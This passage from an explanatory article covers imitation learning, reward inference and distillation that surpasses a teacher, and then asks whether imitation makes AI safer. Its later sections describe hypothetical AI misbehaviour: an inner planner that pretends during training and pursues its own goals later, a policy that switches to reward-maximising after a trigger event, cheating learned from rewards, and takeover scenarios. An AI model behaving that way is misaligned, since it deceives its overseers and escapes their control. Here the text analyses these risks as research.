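If we reverse both the reward and the planner in a sensible explanation of a person's behaviour, we get another explanation that is about equally simple and predicts the same behaviour. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell the person's real aims from their exact opposite.

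The argument that a sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones is informal and relies on how much detail human biases contain. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is very short.

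The basic theorem doesn't depend on any of this. To separate aims from errors, a developer has to add assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they seem to share many of these assumptions. The Bradley–Terry model also includes one, that judges are noisily rational when they choose between two answers.

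The developer can also set a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible performance. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within its limit. For example, suppose a second demonstrator always gives A, and the developer knows that A is at most two points worse than the best answer. The developer can then rule out every reward that scores another answer more than two points above A.

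Kim and colleagues prove that enough varied demonstrators can rule out all rewards except those under which the truly best policy is close to optimal, even if no demonstrator was close to optimal. They also construct cases where their method is almost exact but the noisily rational model, given the same demonstrations, still has a large error. But a declaration that is too strict can exclude the true reward. A reward that scores every answer equally is never excluded, so the developer also needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that remain.

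### Making the imitator worse on purpose

T-REX learned to play Atari games from ranked playthroughs, but someone had to supply the ranking. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) replaced that ranking with an assumption. Its method, D-REX, has four steps.

1. A model learns to imitate the demonstrator by supervised learning.
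2. The model plays with different amounts of noise. At noise level ε, it takes a random action with probability ε and its usual action otherwise.
3. The developer ranks the playthroughs by noise level, with the least noisy first.
4. T-REX learns a reward from this ranking, and a new agent trains on the reward.

D-REX assumes that the imitator performs better than random play and that adding noise makes it worse. Suppose the imitator chooses the best of many possible actions with probability b, and noise replaces its choice with a random action with probability ε. The noisy version then makes a worse choice with probability of about 1 − b(1 − ε). For an imitator that is right 60% of the time, this rises from 40% without noise to 70% at ε = 0.5 and about 100% at ε = 1. Events that become more common as noise increases, such as collisions, are probably bad, while events that are equally common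 at every noise level probably don't matter.

The paper also gives a condition that guarantees a better result than the demonstrator's. If the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, the condition is

J(best policy) − J(demonstrations) > e_policy + 2 · e_reward / (1 − γ)

The left side is how far the demonstrator falls short of the best possible policy. On the right, e_policy measures how much the new agent's behaviour differs from the best policy's, e_reward is the largest error in the learned reward at any step, and γ is the discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 adds 2 points to the right side. If the demonstrator falls 5 points short, the guarantee holds if e_policy is below 3. A poor demonstrator is therefore easier to beat, but checking the condition requires the true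 reward, which the developer doesn't have.

Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on two simulated robots and seven Atari games. The demonstrators were agents that had only partly finished training.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX | Supervised imitation | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 2,072 | 944 | 2,700 |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | 973 | −116 | 85 |
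| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,269 | 1,778 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 94.7 | 29.8 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 248 | 83.4 | 62.4 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −9.5 | 8.6 | −3.4 |
| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 22,544 | 1,014 | 738 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 801 | 530 | 554 |
| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 1,123 | 427 | 365 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration's real score in eight of the nine tasks, though it never received real scores during training. The scores for all three methods are the best of three runs. The Q*bert result came from a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. An agent rewarded only for surviving did worse than D-REX in every game except Pong, so D-REX had learned more than how to stay alive.

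Supervised imitation mostly stayed near or below the average demonstration, as expected. Surprisingly, adversarial imitation on Hopper scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. It had only one demonstration to copy, so it may have made a poor match that happened to raise its score. Beating the demonstrator therefore doesn't prove that a method has inferred the demonstrator's aim.

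Part of D-REX's success must come from the games, where random actions have visible consequences, such as crashes, that the original demonstrations may not contain. The four-answer example has no such consequences, and the assumption that noise makes the imitator worse is false there. Choosing at random averages 6.25, so adding noise to an imitator that averages 4.9 improves it. As noise increases, B and C become rarer while A and D become more common, so the learned reward would again rank B first, followed by C, A and D.

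The assumption usually holds for real text, but a reward that learns to recognise gibberish may not distinguish a good answer from a fluent, mediocre one.

### Rewards hidden in a fine-tuned model

SFT changes the probabilities a model gives to different answers, and several methods treat those changes as a reward. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, trained a reward model to distinguish a model's answers after SFT from its answers before SFT. They avoided using the demonstrations as the good examples because GPT-4 had written them, and a reward model could have learned to recognise GPT-4's phrasing instead of what made its answers good.

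They then drew many answers from the SFT model and returned the one with the highest reward. On helpfulness prompts, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the chosen answer to the SFT model's ordinary answer 93% of the time and preferred the ordinary answer 3% of the time. On harmlessness prompts, the figures were 68% and 18%. A reward model trained on comparisons did slightly better on helpfulness and worse on harmlessness. These results show an improvement over SFT, but GPT-4 didn't compare the chosen answers with the demonstrations.

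Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, calculate a reward directly from two versions of the model, without training a separate reward model. The reward for each token is

log π_SFT − log π_half

where π_half is a copy of the model saved halfway through SFT. The model then trains on this reward with reinforcement learning. The added assumption is that whatever SFT made more likely in its second half is better, so moving further in the same direction will improve the model.

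The subtraction also prevents a bias towards short answers. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so with log π_SFT alone as the reward, each extra token would lower an answer's total reward or leave it unchanged. When Li and colleagues left out the halfway copy, their models won only 40% to 51% of comparisons with the SFT model.

In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters with the full reward beat their SFT versions 55% to 67% of the time. They also did better than SPIN on every benchmark. But the paper doesn't compare them with the language models that wrote the demonstrations, so it doesn't show an improvement over the demonstrators.

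The paper proves that SFT is equivalent to a form of IRL, and that the inferred reward becomes more accurate as the policy gets closer to the demonstrator. An accurate reward here is one that explains the demonstrator's behaviour, including its mistakes. Suppose that halfway through SFT, the model in the running example gives B 47.5% of the time and D 2.5%, and that it matches the demonstrator at the end. The reward is then 0.05 for B, zero for A and C, and minus infinity for D. Here the developer deliberately overshoots the demonstrator in the same direction that SPIN could by accident. In both cases, the direction comes from the difference between the model and the demonstrator, which may have little to do with quality.

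### Judging reasoning by the answer it reaches

A developer can avoid rewarding authorship by labelling the model's own attempts according to where they end up. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this for problems that have a definite final answer. Their method, R-AIRL, trains a critic on two groups of worked solutions:

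- **Good:** the expert's solutions, and the model's solutions that reach the same final answer as the expert.
- **Bad:** the model's solutions that reach a different answer, and copies of the expert's solutions with errors inserted.

Both groups contain expert text and model text, so the critic can't tell them apart just by recognising the author. R-AIRL assumes that the expert's final answer is right and that reasoning which reaches it is usually sound. The model can then earn a high reward for reasoning that looks nothing like the expert's. But if the expert's answer is wrong, a correct solution is labelled bad, so the expert still limits the accuracy of the final answers.

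Fanconi and colleagues compared R-AIRL with SFT using three models and three sets of problems. They tried scoring every token, every fifteenth token or only the last. With the best of these choices for each pairing of model and problem set, R-AIRL beat SFT in seven of nine cases. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it raised the three models' accuracy from 70.1% to 85.8%, from 66.6% to 80.6% and from 76.6% to 90.4%. Scoring every token could fail badly, and reduced the first model's accuracy to 38.4%.

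After training, using the critic to choose among 16 solutions gave higher accuracy than choosing at random in 26 of 27 cases. The critic's scores also often showed where a mistake was. When the researchers inserted an error into a correct solution, the largest drop in score fell within seven tokens of the error up to 86% of the time, compared with 56% by chance.

These tests don't measure whether the models became better than the experts. On GSM8K, the human-written solutions define the correct answers, so the experts are always right. The main comparison also leaves out each model's accuracy before training, so some of R-AIRL's advantage may come from SFT having made the models less accurate.

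### Learning one person's style from a few examples

DITTO, from Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, adapts a model to a person or task using fewer than ten demonstrations. It starts with a short round of SFT, then repeatedly samples answers from the model and trains it by DPO on a fixed ranking:

demonstrations > latest model's answers > earlier models' answers

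In each batch, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with the latest model's answer, 20% compare a demonstration with an earlier model's answer, and 10% compare answers from two versions of the model. As in SPIN, the labels depend only on the source of each answer, so DITTO assumes that the demonstrator is always at least as good as the model and that the model improves each round.

Shaikh and colleagues state that DITTO can nevertheless beat the demonstrator, and give a condition that guarantees it:

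J* − J(p_data) > α · D(π‖π*) − α · D(π‖π_start)

Here α is the weight of the KL penalty, π_start is the model after the first round of SFT, π* is the best policy under the penalty, and J* is the average reward of π* minus its penalty. The penalised reward of any policy π equals J* − α · D(π‖π*), and adding back the penalty gives its average reward. The inequality therefore only restates that the policy's reward is higher than the demonstrations' and doesn't show what would make it higher.

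The derivation also defines the demonstrator as the policy with the highest expected reward. Under that definition, no policy can beat the demonstrator on average, though one could beat a small sample of unusually weak demonstrations.

In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, DITTO's win rate on emails, articles and blog posts was on average 11 percentage points higher than SFT's and 20 points higher than SPIN's. In a second test, 16 people edited emails that GPT-4 had drafted, and DITTO learned from the edited versions. It did 12 points better than SFT and 28 points better than prompts the participants had written themselves. These results show that DITTO learns a person's style from very few examples, but not that it writes better than that person. It may not need to when the goal is to imitate someone's style, because a good answer is then largely whatever that person would write.

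### Going past a teacher deliberately

The clearest evidence of a language model passing its demonstrator in this way comes from on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's token probabilities on answers that the student writes. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that this is the same as maximising the reward log(π_teacher/π_start) minus a KL penalty with a weight of 1, where π_start is the student before training. They then multiply the reward by a factor λ, which changes the optimum to

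π ∝ π_teacher · ( π_teacher / π_start )^(λ − 1)

At λ = 1, the student copies the teacher. Above 1, it continues past the teacher in the direction from the starting model to the teacher. At λ = 1.25, training adds a quarter of the log-ratio to the ordinary distillation signal (*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, 2026).

This works best when the teacher is a copy of the student already trained with reinforcement learning. If that training reached its optimum for a reward r with a KL penalty of weight β, then log(π_teacher/π_start) equals r/β plus a constant. Multiplying this log-ratio by λ has the same effect as training the teacher again with the smaller penalty β/λ.

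If the teacher in the four-answer example is the optimal policy at β = 10, it averages 5.9. Compared with the starting model, it gives D 1.57 times as often, A 1.28 times, B 1.05 times and C 0.64 times, which is the correct order of quality. Ranking the answers by the teacher's frequencies alone would put C above D, because the teacher gives C 19% of the time and D only 8%. With λ = 1.25 the student would average 6.0, and with λ = 5 it would average 7.8.

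Yang and colleagues trained two such teachers from a 4-billion-parameter model, one on mathematics and one on programming, using automatic checks as the reward. They then distilled each teacher into the original model.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4% | 52.4% |
| Teacher | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| Student, λ = 1 | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0% | 62.1% |
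| One student with both teachers, λ = 1.25 | 47.7% | 62.0% |

These are average accuracies over four mathematics and three programming benchmarks, so this experiment compares the student directly with its demonstrator. The gains over the teachers are small, but they don't seem to come from stopping the teacher's training too soon. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher only to 46.9%, whereas the student reached 48.0% in 50 steps of distillation. The models answered at a temperature of 1, so low-temperature sampling doesn't explain the gains either. But the student's answers were longer, which may have helped.

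A 4-billion-parameter student didn't surpass a 30-billion-parameter teacher that scored 59.7% on mathematics. The student reached 42.6% at λ = 1 and 45.3% at λ = 1.25. In this setup, the log-ratio also reflects differences between the two models that are unrelated to the teacher's reinforcement learning. In a separate test with a 1.7-billion-parameter student, results improved when the researchers measured the teacher's change from its own earlier version. Human demonstrators have no such earlier version, so a developer can't use the same comparison to separate the demonstrators' aims from their habits.

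Two later methods create the contrast in other ways. *RISE* (2026) needs no separate teacher. It trains a model briefly on verifiable rewards, extrapolates the resulting change, and distils the extrapolated model back into the original. *DreOPD* (2026) applies the idea to flow-matching models, which typically generate images. It measures the teacher's improvement relative to a deliberately worsened model. Like adding noise in D-REX, this assumes that the way the model got worse is the opposite of the way to make it better.

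Any mistakes the teacher learned grow along with its improvements. In the example with E, the worthless answer that the reward model overrates, a student that learned from the optimal policy at β = 1 with λ = 2 would reach the optimum for β = 0.5. Average quality would fall from 8.3 to 4.9. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, λ = 1.5 could make training unstable and lower accuracy. *REOPD* (2026) notes that applying one factor to every token can amplify extreme rewards, and that developers have to choose the factor separately for each training setting.

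## Whether the ceiling makes imitation safer

A system trained for results may get them in ways its developers never anticipated and would have forbidden. An imitator tends to do what its demonstrators do, and some researchers regard that limit as a safety feature. *Against mimicry* (Christiano, 2015) describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it wouldn't scheme to take over the world unless its user would.

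In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) use this idea to argue that an advanced imitator very likely wouldn't cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who had it would accept extinction. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and an advanced imitator should imitate humans well. They contrast imitators with long-term planning agents trained to be as competent as possible, and want regulators to restrict those agents without burdening imitators.

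The argument assumes that the demonstrations come from humans, that the imitation stays accurate in situations no demonstrator has faced, and that nobody later trains the imitator for results. Its conclusion covers only extinction, not ordinary harms such as fraud.

People who say that imitation limits a model can mean three different things:

- **Average output:** the model's answers are no better on average than the demonstrations. The one-line proof establishes this for a perfect match.
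- **Worst output:** the model never does anything worse than its demonstrators do. This also holds for a perfect match, but a near-match only limits how often the model does something worse, not how bad it is.
- **Internal ability:** the model can't do anything its demonstrators can't. The proof doesn't support this at all, because it concerns only the answers a model gives.

### How often a near-match does something new

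Suppose a model gives answers that the demonstrator never gives with total probability q. Only 1 − q is left for the demonstrator's own answers, so the divergence D(p_data‖π) is at least −log(1 − q). Rearranging gives

q ≤ 1 − e^(−D(p_data‖π))

In the four-answer example, the starting model's divergence of 0.053 limits q to at most 5.1%. The model gives answer D, which the demonstrator never gives, 5% of the time.

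D happened to be the best answer. If it were a catastrophic answer with a quality of −1,000,000, the SFT loss would be the same, but the model's average quality would be about −50,000. To guarantee that such answers appear less than once in a million, the divergence would have to be below about 0.000001. Models that write long answers have much larger divergences, and the bound is the same whether the differences are harmless changes in wording or dangerous ones.

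A random error is very unlikely to produce a working plan for world domination, so the lack of a strict guarantee doesn't refute Cohen and Hutter's conclusion. But without that guarantee, the conclusion depends on a judgement about which errors are plausible, as well as on the mathematics.

A model that perfectly matches its demonstrations also reproduces any harmful behaviour in them. If one in every thousand messages in the data is deliberately misleading, a perfect imitator that writes a million messages will mislead people about a thousand times. The rate will also be much higher for some prompts than others. If a prompt reads like the start of a con artist's letter, the imitator will continue it as a con artist would, and users can choose to write such prompts.

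### Unwilling or unable

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that humans have never taken total control because they haven't been able to, so we can't conclude that they would refrain if they had the chance. The demonstrations contain no examples of a person with that much power, so we can't tell from them what a good imitation of one would do. The reader expected that more than 10% of people would take 10 trillion dollars without others' broad consent if they could get away with it.

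Another reader replied that most people lose interest in taking risks for more wealth once they have plenty, and that people usually gain power gradually. A good imitator would share both traits. The first reader accepted that imitators might avoid large risks, but still thought lack of ability was the main thing that had stopped people.

This objection is stronger against the first half of Cohen and Hutter's argument than the second. Many people might seize power, but far fewer would want everyone dead, and the objector was also fairly confident of that. An imitator of an ambitious person might therefore be a tyrant without causing extinction. The objector agreed that imitation is probably safe, but only because imitators probably won't become powerful enough to be dangerous, which makes safety depend on the imitator's ability.

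### Predicting a mistake without being prone to it

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting what people write can take more ability than writing it. One example is a list in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. A writer can choose 101 and 103, multiply them, and write "10403, 101, 103". A model predicting what follows 10403 must find its factors. For primes with hundreds of digits, factoring the product is far harder than computing it.

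The result for average quality still holds here. A model that matches the text perfectly gives the right factors every time because the text does. But the writer might be unable to find the factors if given only the product. The ceiling is therefore the quality of the recorded text, which can be higher than anything its writer could produce from the same prompt. Similarly, researchers learn the results in a scientific paper by running experiments, while the model has to predict them from the description of the method.

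Yudkowsky also compares the model to an actress who plays a particular person and guesses which mistakes that person will make. If she guesses correctly, the audience sees those mistakes, but she isn't necessarily prone to them herself. The chess models trained on weak players' games are a modest real example, because they could play better at a low temperature than their ordinary samples suggested.

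Some readers objected that a perfect predictor's abilities are weak evidence of what a real model can do, since a real model may stop improving long before its predictions are perfect. Many other tasks, such as calculating digits of pi, also allow superhuman performance, but not everyone who attempts them achieves it. Yudkowsky endorsed a narrower reading of his essay, that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability. He also wrote in the essay that GPT-4 was still less capable than humans in many ways.

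The argument shows that imitation doesn't cap a model's internal ability. It doesn't show how much extra ability a given model has, or that the model would use that ability for anything except prediction.

### Whether an imitator could have its own plans

An imitator might still be dangerous if part of it pursued its own goal. Cohen and Hutter respond to six arguments that this or something similar would happen, and they find none of them convincing.

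Three of the arguments concern a planner inside the model:

- **Directing attention.** Good prediction requires choices about what to think about, and those choices serve the goal of predicting accurately. Whatever makes them might seek control over humanity to get more resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that each prediction is a short-term goal, and that these choices have only ever affected the computation they are part of. The simplest model of their effects therefore stops there, and gives the planner no reason to act on the outside world.
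- **Simulating human planning.** A model that can imitate people's planning must be able to plan, and might plan to control people. The reply is that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. A model might work out which emails someone would send to get computers manufactured, but unless something sends those emails, no factory receives an order.
- **Pretending during training.** A planner might imitate people well during training, so that training leaves its goals alone, and pursue those goals afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that a planner that has existed only inside a prediction has little reason to believe in a world that lasts beyond the next training step. Its only useful job would be to let the imitating part of the model run, which a fixed setting could do just as well. Training would therefore tend to wear the planner away.

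The other three arguments concern what the model learns from the data. One is that a model might learn the rule "achieve this goal in the best possible way" because it is simpler than "achieve it as a human would". Cohen and Hutter respond that no human has ever pursued a goal by first taking over the world, and that an advanced model would notice the difference.

A model might also continue a story about an AI that takes over the world, and act it out. But a human author can only describe such a takeover in outline, so a faithful imitation of the author wouldn't contain a plan that works. The strangest argument is that intelligent beings elsewhere might broadcast data identical to ours, then slip in a harmful mistake. Cohen and Hutter reply that the data has a simpler explanation that doesn't involve these beings.

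The answer about pretending during training is the weakest, because it depends on how the network is built. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge this and say they haven't proved that training would remove the planner. They also point out that the 2019 paper behind the argument discusses reinforcement learning, so it provides little evidence about imitators. Both sides are reasoning about systems far more advanced than any that existed when they wrote, and neither offers an experiment that would settle the question.

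### When the machine can't do it the human way

Christiano's main objection to the copycat is that machines and people have different abilities. In one example, a person stacks blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as a person does.

By most measures, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time, even though the person does this only by accident, one time in twenty. The divergence D(π‖p_data) is then log(1/0.05), or about 3. If the robot ever stacked the blocks slowly, the divergence would be infinite, because the person never does that. A discriminator would also correctly classify every slow success as the robot's.

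This undermines imitation's promise of safety as well as competence. The robot only does things a person would do, but it does them every time, which no person would. If the task were driving, the closest available imitation of a good driver might do nothing but repeat the driver's lapses.

Christiano's remedy in *Mimicry and meeting halfway* has the demonstrator work in a way the machine can copy. The person and the machine both attempt the task, and a discriminator guesses which is which. The person has to complete the task while looking as much like the machine as possible, and the machine tries to look like the person. In the block example, the person would slow down to ten seconds, and the robot could then succeed by copying. The method fails if the two have no shared way of doing the task, such as when one can only walk and the other can only crawl.

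### Competing with systems trained for results

A safe method is of limited use if developers abandon it for a more capable one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) credits imitation with many of the same safety benefits as its own proposal, but finds no reason to expect an imitator to generalise beyond the ability of the people it imitates. The paper instead proposes having a model predict people who don't yet exist, such as experts more capable than any in the data, though this too is limited to what some conceivable human could produce.

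In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano doubts that human ability is a fixed limit. Demonstrators can use AI systems, and a model that imitates an AI-assisted person might far exceed what people can do alone. (The demonstrations would then be only as safe as the assistants.) Christiano thinks the difficulty of imitation is a bigger problem, because learning to act just like a person is often harder than learning to achieve the same goal by other means.

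Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), accepts much of the safety argument but expects developers to stop relying on imitation. In Byrnes's view, a model that gets its abilities from imitating people isn't ruthless by default, because most people aren't, but it can't go far beyond what people have already worked out. To get further, developers will train systems to achieve results by whatever means work, and Byrnes expects those systems to lie and manipulate when it helps.

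One reader replied that people invented writing and science, so a perfect imitator of people should be able to make comparable discoveries. According to Byrnes, a language model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying a subject, but can't imitate the learning itself well enough to apply it to a new subject. The reader saw this as incomplete imitation of people, not a limit on imitation. If the reader is right, better imitation might produce new discoveries while keeping human-like motives.

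Developers already add training for results to imitation, and how much they add may matter. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes illustrates this with made-up odds that a model will solve a difficult proof: 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on preferences and 30% after training on verifiable rewards. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining provides about 95% of the improvement. Byrnes therefore thinks that present models get most of their abilities from imitation, and that their generally decent behaviour is some evidence of decent motives. But in this example the last stage makes success 30 times more likely, and such training can likewise make cheating more common if cheating earns the reward.

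### Why staying close to an imitator may not help

Developers who train an imitator further to maximise a reward often use a KL penalty to try to preserve its good behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can fail even if the demonstrators are completely trustworthy. This is compatible with the other paper, which concerns pure imitators rather than imitators trained further on a reward.

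Suppose the demonstrators never take a certain dangerous action, and the imitator π takes it once in a million times. Imitation training makes D(p_data‖π) small, which allows such rare departures. A new policy π′ that always took the action would have an infinite divergence from the demonstrators, D(π′‖p_data), but its divergence from the imitator, D(π′‖π), would be only log(1,000,000), or about 13.8. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the action would be worthwhile if it earned about 1.4 more reward than the alternatives.

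A good imitator has to give such actions some probability because its data don't determine what people would do in a new situation. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an ideal predictor that gives every possible rule some weight, and simpler rules more. If a person has never emailed the White House, data that fit the rule "act as this person would" fit the rule "act as this person would until the first email to the White House, then maximise reward" equally well. If the longer rule takes 20 more bits to describe, the predictor gives it about a millionth of the weight of the shorter one, and more data can't reduce that fraction until the first email to the White House is sent.

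A policy trained for reward can start following the longer rule once the event occurs. A real rule of this kind would take more than 20 bits to describe, but the total KL divergence wouldn't grow with the time the policy spent following it. More demonstrations help only by making simple, unprecedented events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

The theorem concerns an idealised predictor, and it implies danger only if the highest rewards come from harmful behaviour. To test whether something similar happens in practice, the researchers trained a policy with a KL penalty for diverging from Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. The policy exploited Mixtral's tendency not to give simple behaviour a very low probability, and the researchers describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

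One proposed alternative is an imitator that asks the demonstrator for help when it is uncertain. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) prove that if an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability is also bounded when this imitator acts instead. Requests for help quickly become rarer. But the exact method takes too much computation to run, so they couldn't test whether it would solve the problem.
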